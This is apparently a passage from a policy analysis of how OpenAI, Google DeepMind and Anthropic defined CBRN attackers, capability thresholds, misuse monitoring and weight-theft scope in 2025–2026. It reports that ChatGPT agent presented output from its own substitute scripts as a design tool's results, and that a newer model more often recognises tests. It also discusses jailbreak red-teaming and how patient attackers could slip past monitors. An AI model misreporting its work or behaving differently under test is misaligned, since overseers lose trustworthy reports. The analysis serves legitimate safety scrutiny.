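OpenAI summarised its threat model as two pathways. Pathway 1, which OpenAI calls its "threshold of record" for High biological capability, is "uplifting novices to acquire or create and deploy known biological threats". This wording adds acquiring and deploying a weapon to the framework's definition of High capability, which covers only creating one, and it omits chemical weapons. Neither pathway includes novices who want a chemical weapon, although the definition covers them and OpenAI had promised in the framework to build safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons.

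Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI described the same threshold as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". That test is harder to meet, because a person might make a known agent and still fail to injure thousands of people with it. OpenAI used this harder version when it said that it had no definitive evidence. It did not say separately whether it had evidence that the model could help a novice to create a known threat, which is the test in the framework.

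Pathway 2 is "directly uplifting experts to create, modify, and deploy known biological threats". OpenAI wrote that experts had identified this additional concerning scenario during threat modelling, and that it had mitigated this pathway before launch too.

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for an expert who wants help with a known pathogen. The High threshold concerns novices and known threats, and the Critical threshold mainly concerns experts and highly dangerous novel threats. OpenAI could have launched without considering that expert and still followed its rules on capability thresholds, so Pathway 2 goes beyond what the High threshold required.

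The word "modify" appears only in Pathway 2, and it makes the distinction between known and novel threats less clear. A known virus that an expert has altered may behave differently from the original, and OpenAI did not say how much a virus must change to count as a novel threat.

OpenAI also did not explain publicly why an expert would need the model. A plausible reason is that expertise in biology is narrow, so a specialist in one technique may be a beginner at another. The specialists who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. These people are not novices, but they may not be experts either. Because the threat model includes pathways for both novices and experts, OpenAI has less need to decide which group they belong to.

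OpenAI probably didn't have to change its safeguards much to cover experts as well as novices, because the safeguards block answers based on their content, regardless of the user's expertise. At launch, a fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a second, slower model assessed how dangerous the answer was and determined whether the user could see it.

Restricting detailed answers also hinders honest scientists, who want them for the same reasons a dishonest one would. OpenAI was therefore building a trusted access programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences, who would get detailed answers to dual-use questions but no help with weaponization. A malicious expert inside a vetted institution would fit Pathway 2 and have better access than almost anyone else. OpenAI judged the programme's risk to be minimal because of its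 strict conditions and vetting, but this was a forecast, since OpenAI had not yet introduced the programme in July 2025.

### Weeks or months of probing

OpenAI concluded from the lifecycle that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently, over weeks or months, to cause harm with its help. Anthropic had reached nearly the same conclusion two months earlier. Both companies had consulted SecureBio, so their agreement is weaker support for the conclusion than agreement between two independent analyses would be.

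OpenAI made preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its work, as Anthropic had. It also uses automated systems and human reviewers to find users who are trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans these users, tries to stop them from coming back under other names, and may report extreme cases to the police.

To test this, OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every red teamer active in that period was queued for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the red teamers were trying to provoke the system, while a real attacker with months to work would have good reason to ask fewer and less conspicuous questions.

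OpenAI considered one version of that slower approach, in which a user gradually asks for more detail or combines harmless-looking answers from different sessions. It rated the risk as low because the novices in its trial had not gained significant uplift. The trial is poor evidence on this point. Participants had at least a day to get familiar with ChatGPT agent, then took two one-hour quizzes and could use it for only one of them. One hour is too short to test what a person might piece together in two months. The trial also tested only novices, and an expert would be better at choosing which harmless questions to ask.

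OpenAI's July card also did not separately discuss the case that Anthropic had provisionally excluded, in which an attacker gets one very useful plan and then works alone.

OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis was "sensitive to a series of assumptions" about threat actors' motivations, resources and levels of effort, and about the kinds of help that AI could give. It promised to revisit these assumptions as conditions changed, and mentioned several developments that might matter:

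- growing hostility between states;
- unexpectedly capable AI models that anyone can use;
- changes in the number and regulation of cloud laboratories (which run experiments for remote customers), synthetic biology providers and contract research organisations.

Each of these could produce a different attacker from the one in the threat model. Hostile states might supply money and trained people. A capable model from another company might let an attacker avoid OpenAI's safeguards entirely. If outside laboratories did more of the practical work with fewer checks, a novice's lack of hands-on skill would matter less. OpenAI did not publish the assumptions or say how much its conclusions would change if one were wrong, so outsiders can't tell how much the analysis depends on them.

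### The claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm

OpenAI claimed that with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". OpenAI no longer argued that its model lacked dangerous ability, so its case for the model's safety depended heavily on this claim.

The claim does not cover an attack that injures dozens of people, because severe harm starts in the thousands. It also does not cover chemical weapons or entirely novel biological ones, since neither appears in the pathways. Within those limits "cannot" is absolute, but OpenAI retreated from it later in the same card by acknowledging that somebody might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considered this risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to learn of any that became public.

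That is a weaker position and a more believable one. It also fits OpenAI's second claim, which assumes the first has failed. OpenAI wrote that if the model does help an attacker and nothing blocks the answer, the company will detect the misuse and respond before severe harm occurs. The wording of both claims follows templates in the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI lists things it might try to establish about a model's safeguards. "Cannot" is best read as the claim OpenAI set out to support, but its evidence supports something closer to "would find it difficult".

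In work that began on o3, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The testing shows that capable people with enough time got past the safeguards. A novice might not have managed it, because the institute had information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker would lack. The expert in Pathway 2 may be closer to the institute's testers than to the novice.

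### What changed for GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI reused most of this account for GPT-5 and added the complications of selling access to developers.

| | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways | Novices and experts, both with known biological threats | The same, word for word |
| Time an attacker needs | Weeks or months | The same, but with an added test of what attackers could get in a short time |
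| Scenarios, lifecycle and critical steps | Explained | A reference to the July card |
| States, terrorist organisations and lone wolves | Examples in the definition of a critical step | Absent |
| Warning about sensitive assumptions | Present | Absent |
| Possible misusers of the product | Users | Users, developers and the developers' own customers |
| Trial with novices | Two waves | No new trial, but a reference to the earlier result |
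| Claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm | Present | The same, word for word |
| Remaining risks | Unclear policy boundaries, gradual leakage, information visible while the agent works, trusted access | The same, except that risks from developer access replace the visible information |

The omissions probably do not mean that OpenAI changed its mind. It referred readers to the July card for its "current threat model", so the critical steps and the warning about assumptions presumably still applied. But someone who reads only the GPT-5 card sees the two pathways without the reasoning behind them, and could think they are firmer conclusions than they are.

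The main addition concerns the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and chemistry and offered through the API, so the company now had to consider both developers and their customers. When a dangerous question arrives through a developer's product, OpenAI may not know whether the developer is responsible or a customer is misusing the product without the developer's knowledge.

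This matters for the assumption about persistent probing, because OpenAI can notice someone asking about a weapon for weeks only if it can tell that the questions come from the same person. It therefore gave developers a way to label each of their end users. Labelling was optional at first, but if harmful biological requests kept coming, OpenAI would recommend it and might cut off developers who declined. It could also ask developers for payment or identity details. The threat model had started with a novice and an expert, and it now also had to include a careless or dishonest business between the attacker and OpenAI.

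To test the API against a different kind of opponent, OpenAI also hired 19 red teamers with doctorates in biological fields. They had ten days to find jailbreaks and see how much useful information an attacker could get in a "short time frame". Half had substantial experience attacking OpenAI's models through the API, and OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology. The red teamers shared their discoveries in a group chat and reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. OpenAI considered the information in three of these specific and practically useful for weapons development, but wrote that its monitoring system would have blocked all three.

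These testers resemble a small team of experts much more than a lone novice, so the exercise is mainly relevant to Pathway 2. It also partly fills the gap OpenAI had left in July, because it tested what an attacker could gain quickly. OpenAI still described weeks or months of probing as the main route to severe harm, but it had begun to check what would happen if that was wrong.

The evidence on novices did not advance in the same way. OpenAI again rated gradual leakage as a low risk based on its novice trial, but that trial had used ChatGPT agent, not GPT-5. Reusing the result may be defensible, since SecureBio had found gpt-5-thinking similar to the older o3, but OpenAI did not make that argument. Microsoft's AI Red Team did examine GPT-5 for CBRN uplift "for novices and experts", among other harms, but its more than 70 human testers were Microsoft's own security and safety specialists,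 who can only estimate what a novice could do.

By the time it published the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also had a specific reason to doubt the word "cannot". The UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI wrote that the jailbreak was still being patched. It added that anyone developing such a jailbreak would in practice have triggered numerous warnings and eventually been banned. This reasonably supports OpenAI's claim about enforcement, but not its claim that users cannot get through.

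### OpenAI's later descriptions

OpenAI still publishes a system card for each major model, including the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. The two pathways from 2025 do not automatically apply to these later models. OpenAI expressly applied them to GPT-5, and it had promised to revise its assumptions as conditions changed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, gives a more general description. The middle of its three tiers of CBRN capability repeats the High threshold of April 2025 almost word for word, including the definition of novices as people with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI's examples for that tier also refer to information that a "non-specialist" would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, a term that fits a physicist or an engineer more easily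 than "novice" does.

The newer framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a novice who could kill 100 people would fall only under the newer framework. OpenAI continues to use both documents and says that their definitions may differ.

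It is now less clear where experts fit in OpenAI's scale. The lowest tier includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". If "minor" describes both the uplift and the lowering of barriers, substantial help to an expert with a known weapon has no tier of its own, just as it had no threshold in April 2025. If "minor" describes only the uplift, OpenAI now puts such help in its lowest tier, although in July 2025 it thought the same danger serious enough to address before launch.

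## Whom did Google DeepMind mean by a "low-resourced actor"?

Google DeepMind did not define the "low-resourced actor" in its CBRN threshold. The company most likely meant an attacker who lacks money, equipment, materials and expert knowledge. The first three are resources in the ordinary sense, but the lack of expert knowledge is an inference from how the company judged its models' answers.

Google DeepMind changed the phrase to "low to medium resourced" in September 2025. Two months later it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not reached the threshold after all, but did not publish the analysis behind that conclusion.

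### The threshold in February 2025

Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), a model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (written procedures for scientific work). That help must also bring a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event".

Clear and accurate protocols do not meet this definition if the attacker still can't carry them out, because the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties has barely changed. Google DeepMind did not say how many deaths make a mass casualty event or how large an increase counts as substantial.

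In the Deep Think model card, Google DeepMind gave this definition but also restated the threshold as significant help "to develop and deploy a CBRN weapon". The restatement covers more of the attacker's work, because deploying a weapon includes delivering it.

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the framework's first version had a narrower biosecurity category. Google DeepMind didn't explain why it described the actor by resources. It may have done so because that description fits all four kinds of weapon more easily than one based on training in a particular science.

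### How the alert threshold works

The alert threshold exists because Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals, and a model could pass a critical capability level between tests. The gap between the threshold and that level has to be at least as large as the progress expected between tests.

Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 100, and models gain at most 15 points between rounds. The alert threshold should then be 85, because a model that scores 85 or more could reach the critical level by the next round. The real CBRN assessment has no single score and also relies on expert judgement, but the timing works the same way.

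Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls this gap a "safety buffer". If a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. An unusually large jump in capability could make that assumption wrong, so the company also tests whenever it detects one.

A model that reaches the alert threshold may still be some way below the critical level or may already have passed it. Under version 2.0, the company then had to assess how close the model was to the critical level and prepare a response plan. If the available safeguards might not be sufficient, the plan could include pausing the model's release or further development.

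### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Deep Think

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro put the model below CBRN Uplift Level 1. Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the CBRN alert threshold, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind had run its full set of tests on Deep Think because it saw "exceptional differences" from the earlier 2.5 Pro models.

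Google DeepMind found that Deep Think provided uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys", meaning parts of the path from a plan to an attack. Some answers were precise and potentially usable, but they did not fully cover every key step.

Such a mixed result is hard to compare with the threshold. If an attack has five essential steps and the model helps greatly with three, an attacker who can already manage the other two is much closer to success, but one who can manage neither still cannot carry out the attack. Whether the model has reached the threshold therefore depends on what a low-resourced actor can already do. The company did not specify this, and said only that it needed further study to decide.

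### Three phrases for the attacker

Google DeepMind used the phrase "low-resourced actor" in the Deep Think card's threshold, its account of threat modelling and its description of the red-team exercise. It also wrote that it had become better at identifying significant uplift to "relevant actors", without saying who they were. They are presumably the attackers in its threat models, whose details it withheld.

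The phrase "motivated threat actor", which describes the person's motive but not their means, comes from a survey of the experts who took part in the red-team exercise. The company asked them how much the model's help would increase such a person's chance of success and how much time it would save that person.

The experts probably had a low-resourced attacker in mind, because the exercise examined what such a person would need. Any who imagined a determined attacker with a good laboratory would have been answering a different question. This matters because the exercise was one of the main reasons Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

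The company's open-ended questions covered a wider range of people, and varied the type of actor, the equipment and the intended harm. A non-expert might ask some of them, but others would mostly occur to someone with a doctorate and many years of experience. The answers to the hardest questions are useful evidence of the model's knowledge, but a low-resourced actor might not know to ask those questions.

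### Do "resources" include skill?

On a narrow reading, a low-resourced actor lacks money, equipment and materials but may have any level of skill. An experienced virologist who has lost access to a laboratory would count. On a broader reading, expertise is also a resource, so the virologist might not count.

Some of Google DeepMind's wording favours the narrow reading. The cybersecurity part of version 2.0 refers to "individuals with limited expertise" and, separately, to "fairly well-resourced threat actors". The company had different words for skill and means, and it used the one for means in its CBRN threshold. The Deep Think card also lists "restricted tools and materials" separately from specialised knowledge and skills.

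The broader reading has better support. A chatbot mainly supplies knowledge, so a threshold for significant help with scientific procedures makes most sense for someone who lacks that knowledge. Google DeepMind also reported that its models often lacked the consistent, verified detail that a low-resourced actor would need to carry out an attack. Outside testers found that Deep Think occasionally made errors that only an expert would recognise. These errors are a much greater obstacle for an attacker who lacks expertise.

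Both readings leave unclear how limited an attacker's resources must be. Google DeepMind gave no budget or level of education, and it did not say whether a low-resourced actor can work in a group. In its security guidance, it added only that such actors were unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing the model's weights.

### Bottlenecks and many interactions

Google DeepMind acknowledged that an attacker would face serious difficulties even with the model's help. It wrote that making these weapons "is not easy" and that attempts are prone to failure. The attacker needs restricted tools and materials, and specialised knowledge and skills.

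The company's experts and outside partners based their threat models on "bottlenecking steps", their term for the complex steps an attacker must complete to succeed. Concentrating on these steps keeps the company from treating all useful information as equally dangerous, because an attacker who saves weeks on routine reading may still fail at one of them.

But different attackers may face different bottlenecks. Someone with a laboratory but little training may struggle with a technique, while a trained scientist without a laboratory may be held up by a lack of equipment. Because Google DeepMind did not define "low-resourced actor", outsiders cannot tell which of these people it had in mind when it chose the steps.

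Google DeepMind also assumed that building a CBRN weapon would take "an extended period of time" and that substantial progress would require "many interactions" with the model, but gave no figure for either. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar assumptions and estimated the time in weeks or months.

The company argued that repeated use makes an attacker easier to catch. Even a weak monitor can therefore be useful against an attacker who needs many exchanges. For example, if monitoring independently has a 2% chance of flagging each dangerous exchange, the probability of at least one flag is about 10% after 5 exchanges and 64% after 50.

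But real exchanges are not independent. An attacker who finds wording that escapes detection once will probably use it again, and one who spreads questions over several accounts may leave no single record that looks suspicious. The company, like OpenAI in July, did not discuss an attacker who gets one very useful answer and then works alone.

### The safeguards and the unpublished safety case

Google DeepMind launched Deep Think with safeguards meant to block answers that would materially assist a CBRN attack. It also limited how much each person could use the model. These limits make harmful information slower to extract and give the company more time to notice an attempt.

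An automated system reviewed past use and flagged possible misuse, and people, including specialists in CBRN weapons, then examined the flagged exchanges. The company called this monitoring slower but more powerful than checks made while a user waits. It detects misuse only after the model has answered, so it relies on the assumption that an attacker needs a long time and many answers. Closing an account in the second week of a long project could still prevent an attack, but not if the attacker already has everything they need.

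The company could disable an account for "egregious" misuse after human review. That standard protects honest scientists who ask difficult questions, but a patient attacker might stay below it by asking questions that each have a plausible research purpose. Red teams tested the safeguards against both universal jailbreaks and ones that work for a single question.

Google DeepMind based its safety case on these measures and on the red teams' results. Under version 2.0, a safety case had to assess how well the safeguards would hold up against the risk, given the likelihood and consequences of misuse. The company required this process only for models that had reached a critical level, but it went through the process for Deep Think before deciding whether the model had reached one.

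Google DeepMind did not publish the safety case, so outsiders cannot see what the company assumed about attackers' numbers, persistence or skill. Outsiders know which safeguards it used, but not how often it expected them to fail or how much failure it would accept.

### From "low-resourced" to "low to medium resourced"

Google DeepMind changed the threshold seven weeks after the Deep Think launch. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published on 22 September 2025, a model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if the uplift it gives "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios" results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

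The new phrase, low to medium resourced actors, covers more attackers, but Google DeepMind did not define "medium resourced" either. It wrote that these actors would probably gain the most from a model's help. This explains why the threshold excludes better-equipped attackers, but not where the upper limit lies.

The test of harm also changed, from an attacker's ability to expected harm, which normally means the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the attacker is ten times as likely to succeed, whatever the weapon. But the model adds 9 expected deaths per attempt if a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, and 9,000 if it would kill a million. Total expected harm would also depend on how many people are likely to try.

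In announcing the new version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most need rigorous governance. That aim is sensible, but achieving it requires numbers that nobody has. The company called its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are lacking.

Version 3.0 also gives more detail on what Google DeepMind may consider in a safety case, including how often people have attempted such misuse and whether another company's public model has the same capability with weaker safeguards. The second factor lets the company consider an attacker's access to other chatbots when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This fits awkwardly with the threshold's baseline, which excludes generative AI.

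### The findings for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

| Model | Attacker in the threshold | CBRN alert threshold | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Low-resourced | Reached | Undecided at launch |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Low to medium resourced | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Low to medium resourced | Not reached | Not reached |

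Gemini 3 Pro's lower result in the table may be due in good part to a change in how Google DeepMind assessed its models. After assessing Deep Think, the company began to look more directly at the additional harm a model might cause and less at capability in isolation. The test scores do not indicate that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than Deep Think in dangerous science. Google DeepMind reported a notable improvement on a benchmark about cloning, a standard laboratory technique for copying DNA, and no statistically significant change on a virology test.

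The Gemini 3 Pro assessment also shows why the meaning of "resources" matters. Outside testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users, but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made things worse for them. If "resources" means only money, a trained biologist with little money is a low-resourced actor and gets some benefit. If it also includes training, the people the threshold concerns may get almost none. Google DeepMind judged that the time savings were too small to add harm at a severe scale, so the definition did not affect its decision, though it could affect a closer one.

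In the same report, the company used another phrase, "novice threat actors", for the attackers represented in an outside laboratory trial. "Novice" refers to skill, which is further evidence for the broader reading, though the company did not say that novices and low-resourced actors were the same people.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to giving such attackers what they need. Google DeepMind had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as accurate and "occasionally actionable", but it called Gemini 3.1 Pro's "highly accurate and actionable". It still placed the newer model below the alert threshold because the instructions for critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough. The company had used much the same reasoning about bottlenecks for Deep Think.

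### Did Google DeepMind settle the question about Deep Think?

Google DeepMind wrote in the Gemini 3 Pro report that its "subsequent analysis confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached CBRN Uplift Level 1.

The company did not describe that analysis. It may have run new tests, reinterpreted the old ones or revised its view of what a low-resourced actor could do. It also did not say whether it had applied the old or the new definition of the threshold, which had changed since August. It mentioned the updated framework only in the next sentence, about Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests, though not conclusively, that it judged Deep Think by the old definition.

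The company said in August that it was undecided, so the later finding does not make its precautions a mistake. It also kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, even though that model was below the alert threshold. Such safeguards on a Gemini model therefore no longer indicate that the company thinks the model is close to the critical level.

### Smaller attacks and Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, kept the same description of the attacker but added a "tracked capability level" for smaller attacks. This level covers models that give low to medium resourced actors enough help to create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm.

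The glossary in version 3.1 explains alert thresholds and tracked levels but not "low to medium resourced". Version 3.1 also gives no number of deaths separating significant harm from severe harm. Google DeepMind may now adjust an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the critical level and the remaining risk is acceptable. Alerts from different years may therefore represent different levels of ability.

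Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assessed the company's newest model against both the critical level and the tracked level for CBRN. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the summary in the accompanying model card "cannot rule out various thresholds". That remark does not identify the thresholds, so it is not evidence that Argon has reached CBRN Uplift Level 1. thezvi also reported that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a poor score is weaker evidence of what it could do for an attacker.

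## Which stronger attackers were set aside?

Anthropic and OpenAI each defined a higher capability threshold for a stronger attacker than the novice at the centre of their 2025 decisions, and each judged that its model could not yet help that attacker enough to matter. Anthropic also listed the hackers against whom its security standard did not promise to protect its models' weights. These exclusions need different justifications, because the first is a claim about what a model can do, while the second accepts that the hackers might steal the weights.

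### State programmes and CBRN-4

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force when Opus 4 launched sets CBRN-4 as the threshold above CBRN-3. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic's examples are designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers. Anthropic added the threshold on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the launch.

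CBRN-4 is not limited to novel weapons, so it could also cover a government already working on a known pathogen if it used a model to finish in half the time. The words "moderately resourced" seem to leave out the richest states, presumably because a country with large, established weapons laboratories would gain less from a model.

Some attackers fall between the two thresholds. A terrorist group with several experienced virologists has more than the basic technical background specified in CBRN-3 but is not a state programme. The ASL-3 classifiers would still screen the group's questions, but Anthropic had no threshold for when a model would become dangerous if such a group used it.

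Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-4. The company's main report gives only the conclusion, and the test results are in the model's system card.

Anthropic treated doubt about whether a model had reached CBRN-3 as enough reason to apply stronger safeguards. It had to rule out CBRN-4, however, because it had not yet written the ASL-4 standards that it expected a model at that threshold to require.

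A developer can plausibly be sure that a model cannot give much help to a state's experts while being unsure whether it can help a graduate, because the experts already know most of what the model could explain. But experts can sometimes get more out of a model than novices can. The specialists who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months, and an expert team would be more likely to catch them. A test on novices is therefore a poor guide to what a state programme could gain.

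### Experts, automation and OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which OpenAI compares to a new agent in the most serious category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches the threshold if, when connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI warned that spreading the ability to create novel threats of this severity could lead to millions of deaths.

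The Critical threshold is only partly about experts, because its condition about automation does not depend on the attacker's skill. If the model and its equipment did all the work, the person giving the instructions could be a novice. This condition also covers known, regulated agents, so the threat would not have to be novel.

The Critical threshold also differs from CBRN-4 in the kind of help to experts that counts. A model that sped up a state team's work on a known pathogen could cross CBRN-4, but that would not make it Critical unless it did the work by itself.

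OpenAI had not specified safeguards for a Critical model, and if a model reached that level, its framework required it to halt further development until it had. Both companies thus had a strong commercial reason to conclude that their models were below the higher threshold. This makes the evidence they published more important, though it doesn't show that they were wrong.

OpenAI reported one exercise for ChatGPT agent that dealt directly with novel weapons. It hired biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, which specialises in life-science work relevant to national security. The experts designed scenarios, tried them on a version of the model without safeguards, and rated each session against OpenAI's risk thresholds. They rated none as Critical. The model was good at drawing together published work on novel threats, but the experts found no significant uplift in designing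 new, feasible and dangerous ones.

This is relevant evidence from suitable people, but OpenAI did not say how many experts took part, how many sessions they held or how long they worked. The experts also compared the model with "existing resources". If those included other AI models available in 2025, the uplift would look smaller than against the tools of 2021, OpenAI's baseline for the High threshold.

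SecureBio's tests give some indication of how close ChatGPT agent was to working alone. The model got a perfect score in nearly every run of a computer exercise in designing DNA fragments. But when SecureBio asked it to use a biological design tool, it could not install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. OpenAI did not offer this failure as evidence about Critical, but a model that invents results when its software fails seems some way from completing a laboratory project without a human.

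The experts' finding on novel weapons is consistent with Heidecke's remark a month before the launch that "we're not yet in the world" of entirely new biological threats (Fortune, 2025).

### Did Google DeepMind have a second level?

Google DeepMind had no CBRN threshold above "CBRN Uplift Level 1" in 2025, although the name suggests one. Its Deep Think model card gives results for seven critical capability levels across four kinds of risk. Only deceptive alignment, the risk that a model secretly works against human control, had a Level 2.

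Google DeepMind therefore had no higher threshold to compare Deep Think with, and it published no finding about state programmes or well-funded teams. A model that could help such a team design a new weapon, but could not help anyone with few resources, would not have reached any of the company's CBRN levels. Most models that help well-resourced attackers would probably help those with few resources too. An exception might be a model whose designs are useful only to someone with a large, well-equipped laboratory.

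Google DeepMind's later changes still leave out well-funded teams. The phrase "low to medium resourced" excludes them, and the level added in April 2026 concerns smaller attacks.

### Which weight thieves did Anthropic plan for?

For theft of model weights, Anthropic classified attackers by how they might get into its systems, not by their knowledge of biology. The ASL-3 security standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights, and Anthropic specified which attackers it meant.

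| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| States | State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with novel attack chains or through a compromised insider |
| Outside groups | Hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop novel attacks using previously unknown software flaws |
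| Employees | "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and insiders compromised by a state |

An attack chain is a series of break-ins, each of which makes the next one possible. A novel chain is harder to stop because defenders have not seen it before.

Whether a state is in scope depends on how it attacks. An intelligence service that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies is in scope, but one that designs an attack for Anthropic alone is not. A state that badly wanted the weights would probably choose a targeted attack, so covering untargeted attacks offers little reassurance about states.

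Anthropic's shorter descriptions of ASL-3 make its protection sound broader than this list does. In its policy, Anthropic summarised the standard as protection against theft by "non-state" attackers. But the ten or so powerful groups and an engineer who steals the weights for money are also non-state attackers, and both were set aside.

### The thief and the user may be different people

Anthropic said it excluded targeted state attacks and the most powerful non-state groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This was the same follow-up assessment that it used to rule out ASL-4, so its judgement that Opus 4 did not require ASL-4 supported both exclusions. If that judgement was wrong, Anthropic had underestimated how much the model could help a state programme, and its reason for leaving the state's hackers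 out of scope no longer held.

Even if the judgement was right, Anthropic's reason for setting aside stronger attackers applies only if the thief keeps the model to itself. If a state stole Opus 4 and gave it to its own weapons scientists, they would gain little on Anthropic's account, because they are already experts and the model is below CBRN-4.

If the state passes the weights to an armed group it supports, or another hacker steals them from the state, the eventual user might be a science graduate with no hacking ability, the sort of person CBRN-3 describes. The harm would come from that novice, so it wouldn't matter that the state itself had little use for the model.

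Anthropic considered this route among its threat variants and thought it unlikely. That estimate is reasonable for many states, since a government that went to great trouble to steal a model would usually want to keep it secret. It is less convincing for a criminal group with state-level means, which might steal the weights to sell them.

To justify the exclusion, Anthropic needs both the estimate of what a thief would do with the weights afterwards and a separate argument about how much the thief would gain from using them. In the security standard, it gave only the argument about the thief's gain.

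A more practical defence is that few companies could keep out a determined intelligence service. If Anthropic had made that a condition of ASL-3, it might have been unable to meet the standard. Its report is consistent with this, since it describes how moving the weights to networks cut off from the outside world may "eventually" be necessary. This is a good argument for setting an achievable standard, but a leaked copy of the weights would still be just as useful to a novice.

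Anthropic also has some defence against attackers it left out of scope. Because the weight files are so large, its limits on outgoing data give it time to notice a theft, even if the attacker has broken through most other defences. In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to tighten them until it became very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

### The change to the insider clause

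On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed the footnote defining which employees are out of scope. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excludes any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision on its policy updates page.

The amendment is a larger change than the word "sophisticated" suggests, because Anthropic defined the term by employees' access rather than their skill. An engineer who regularly works on systems that process the weights counts as sophisticated even if they know nothing about hacking, while a gifted hacker in the accounts department counts as basic. The amendment therefore set aside the employees with the easiest route to the weights.

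Anthropic's reason for excluding states does not fit insiders. A state weapons programme may gain little from Opus 4 because it already has experts, but an Anthropic engineer may have a computer science degree and no training in biology. That engineer could steal the model and also be the kind of novice described in CBRN-3. In the footnote, Anthropic did not apply its reason to insiders and wrote only that it was committed to improving protections against them as it prepared for higher security levels.

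Critics could object that Anthropic lowered its standard just before it had to meet it. Under the earlier wording, the company would apparently have had to show that it was highly protected against an ordinary engineer with routine access to the weights, a requirement the new wording removed. Anthropic would have had little need for the change if it had been confident of showing this.

That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Anthropic may have always meant to exclude these employees and later found that the old footnote was badly worded. A company also has to let some people work on its models, and it is hard to stop them from abusing access that their jobs require. But the clarification made the standard easier to meet, so it would have looked better if Anthropic had made it well before the deadline.

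After the amendment, Anthropic no longer had to demonstrate that its controls on privileged employees were good enough, but it still had controls in place. Anyone who needed the weights had to get a second person's approval, log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and their access expired automatically. These controls apply to the insiders whom Anthropic had excluded, and they would make it harder for one dishonest engineer to act alone.

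### Google DeepMind's SL2 and OpenAI's missing list

Google DeepMind referred to RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5, to describe its protection against theft. RAND designed SL2 to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or use untargeted attacks. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 and SL5 cover the most capable states.

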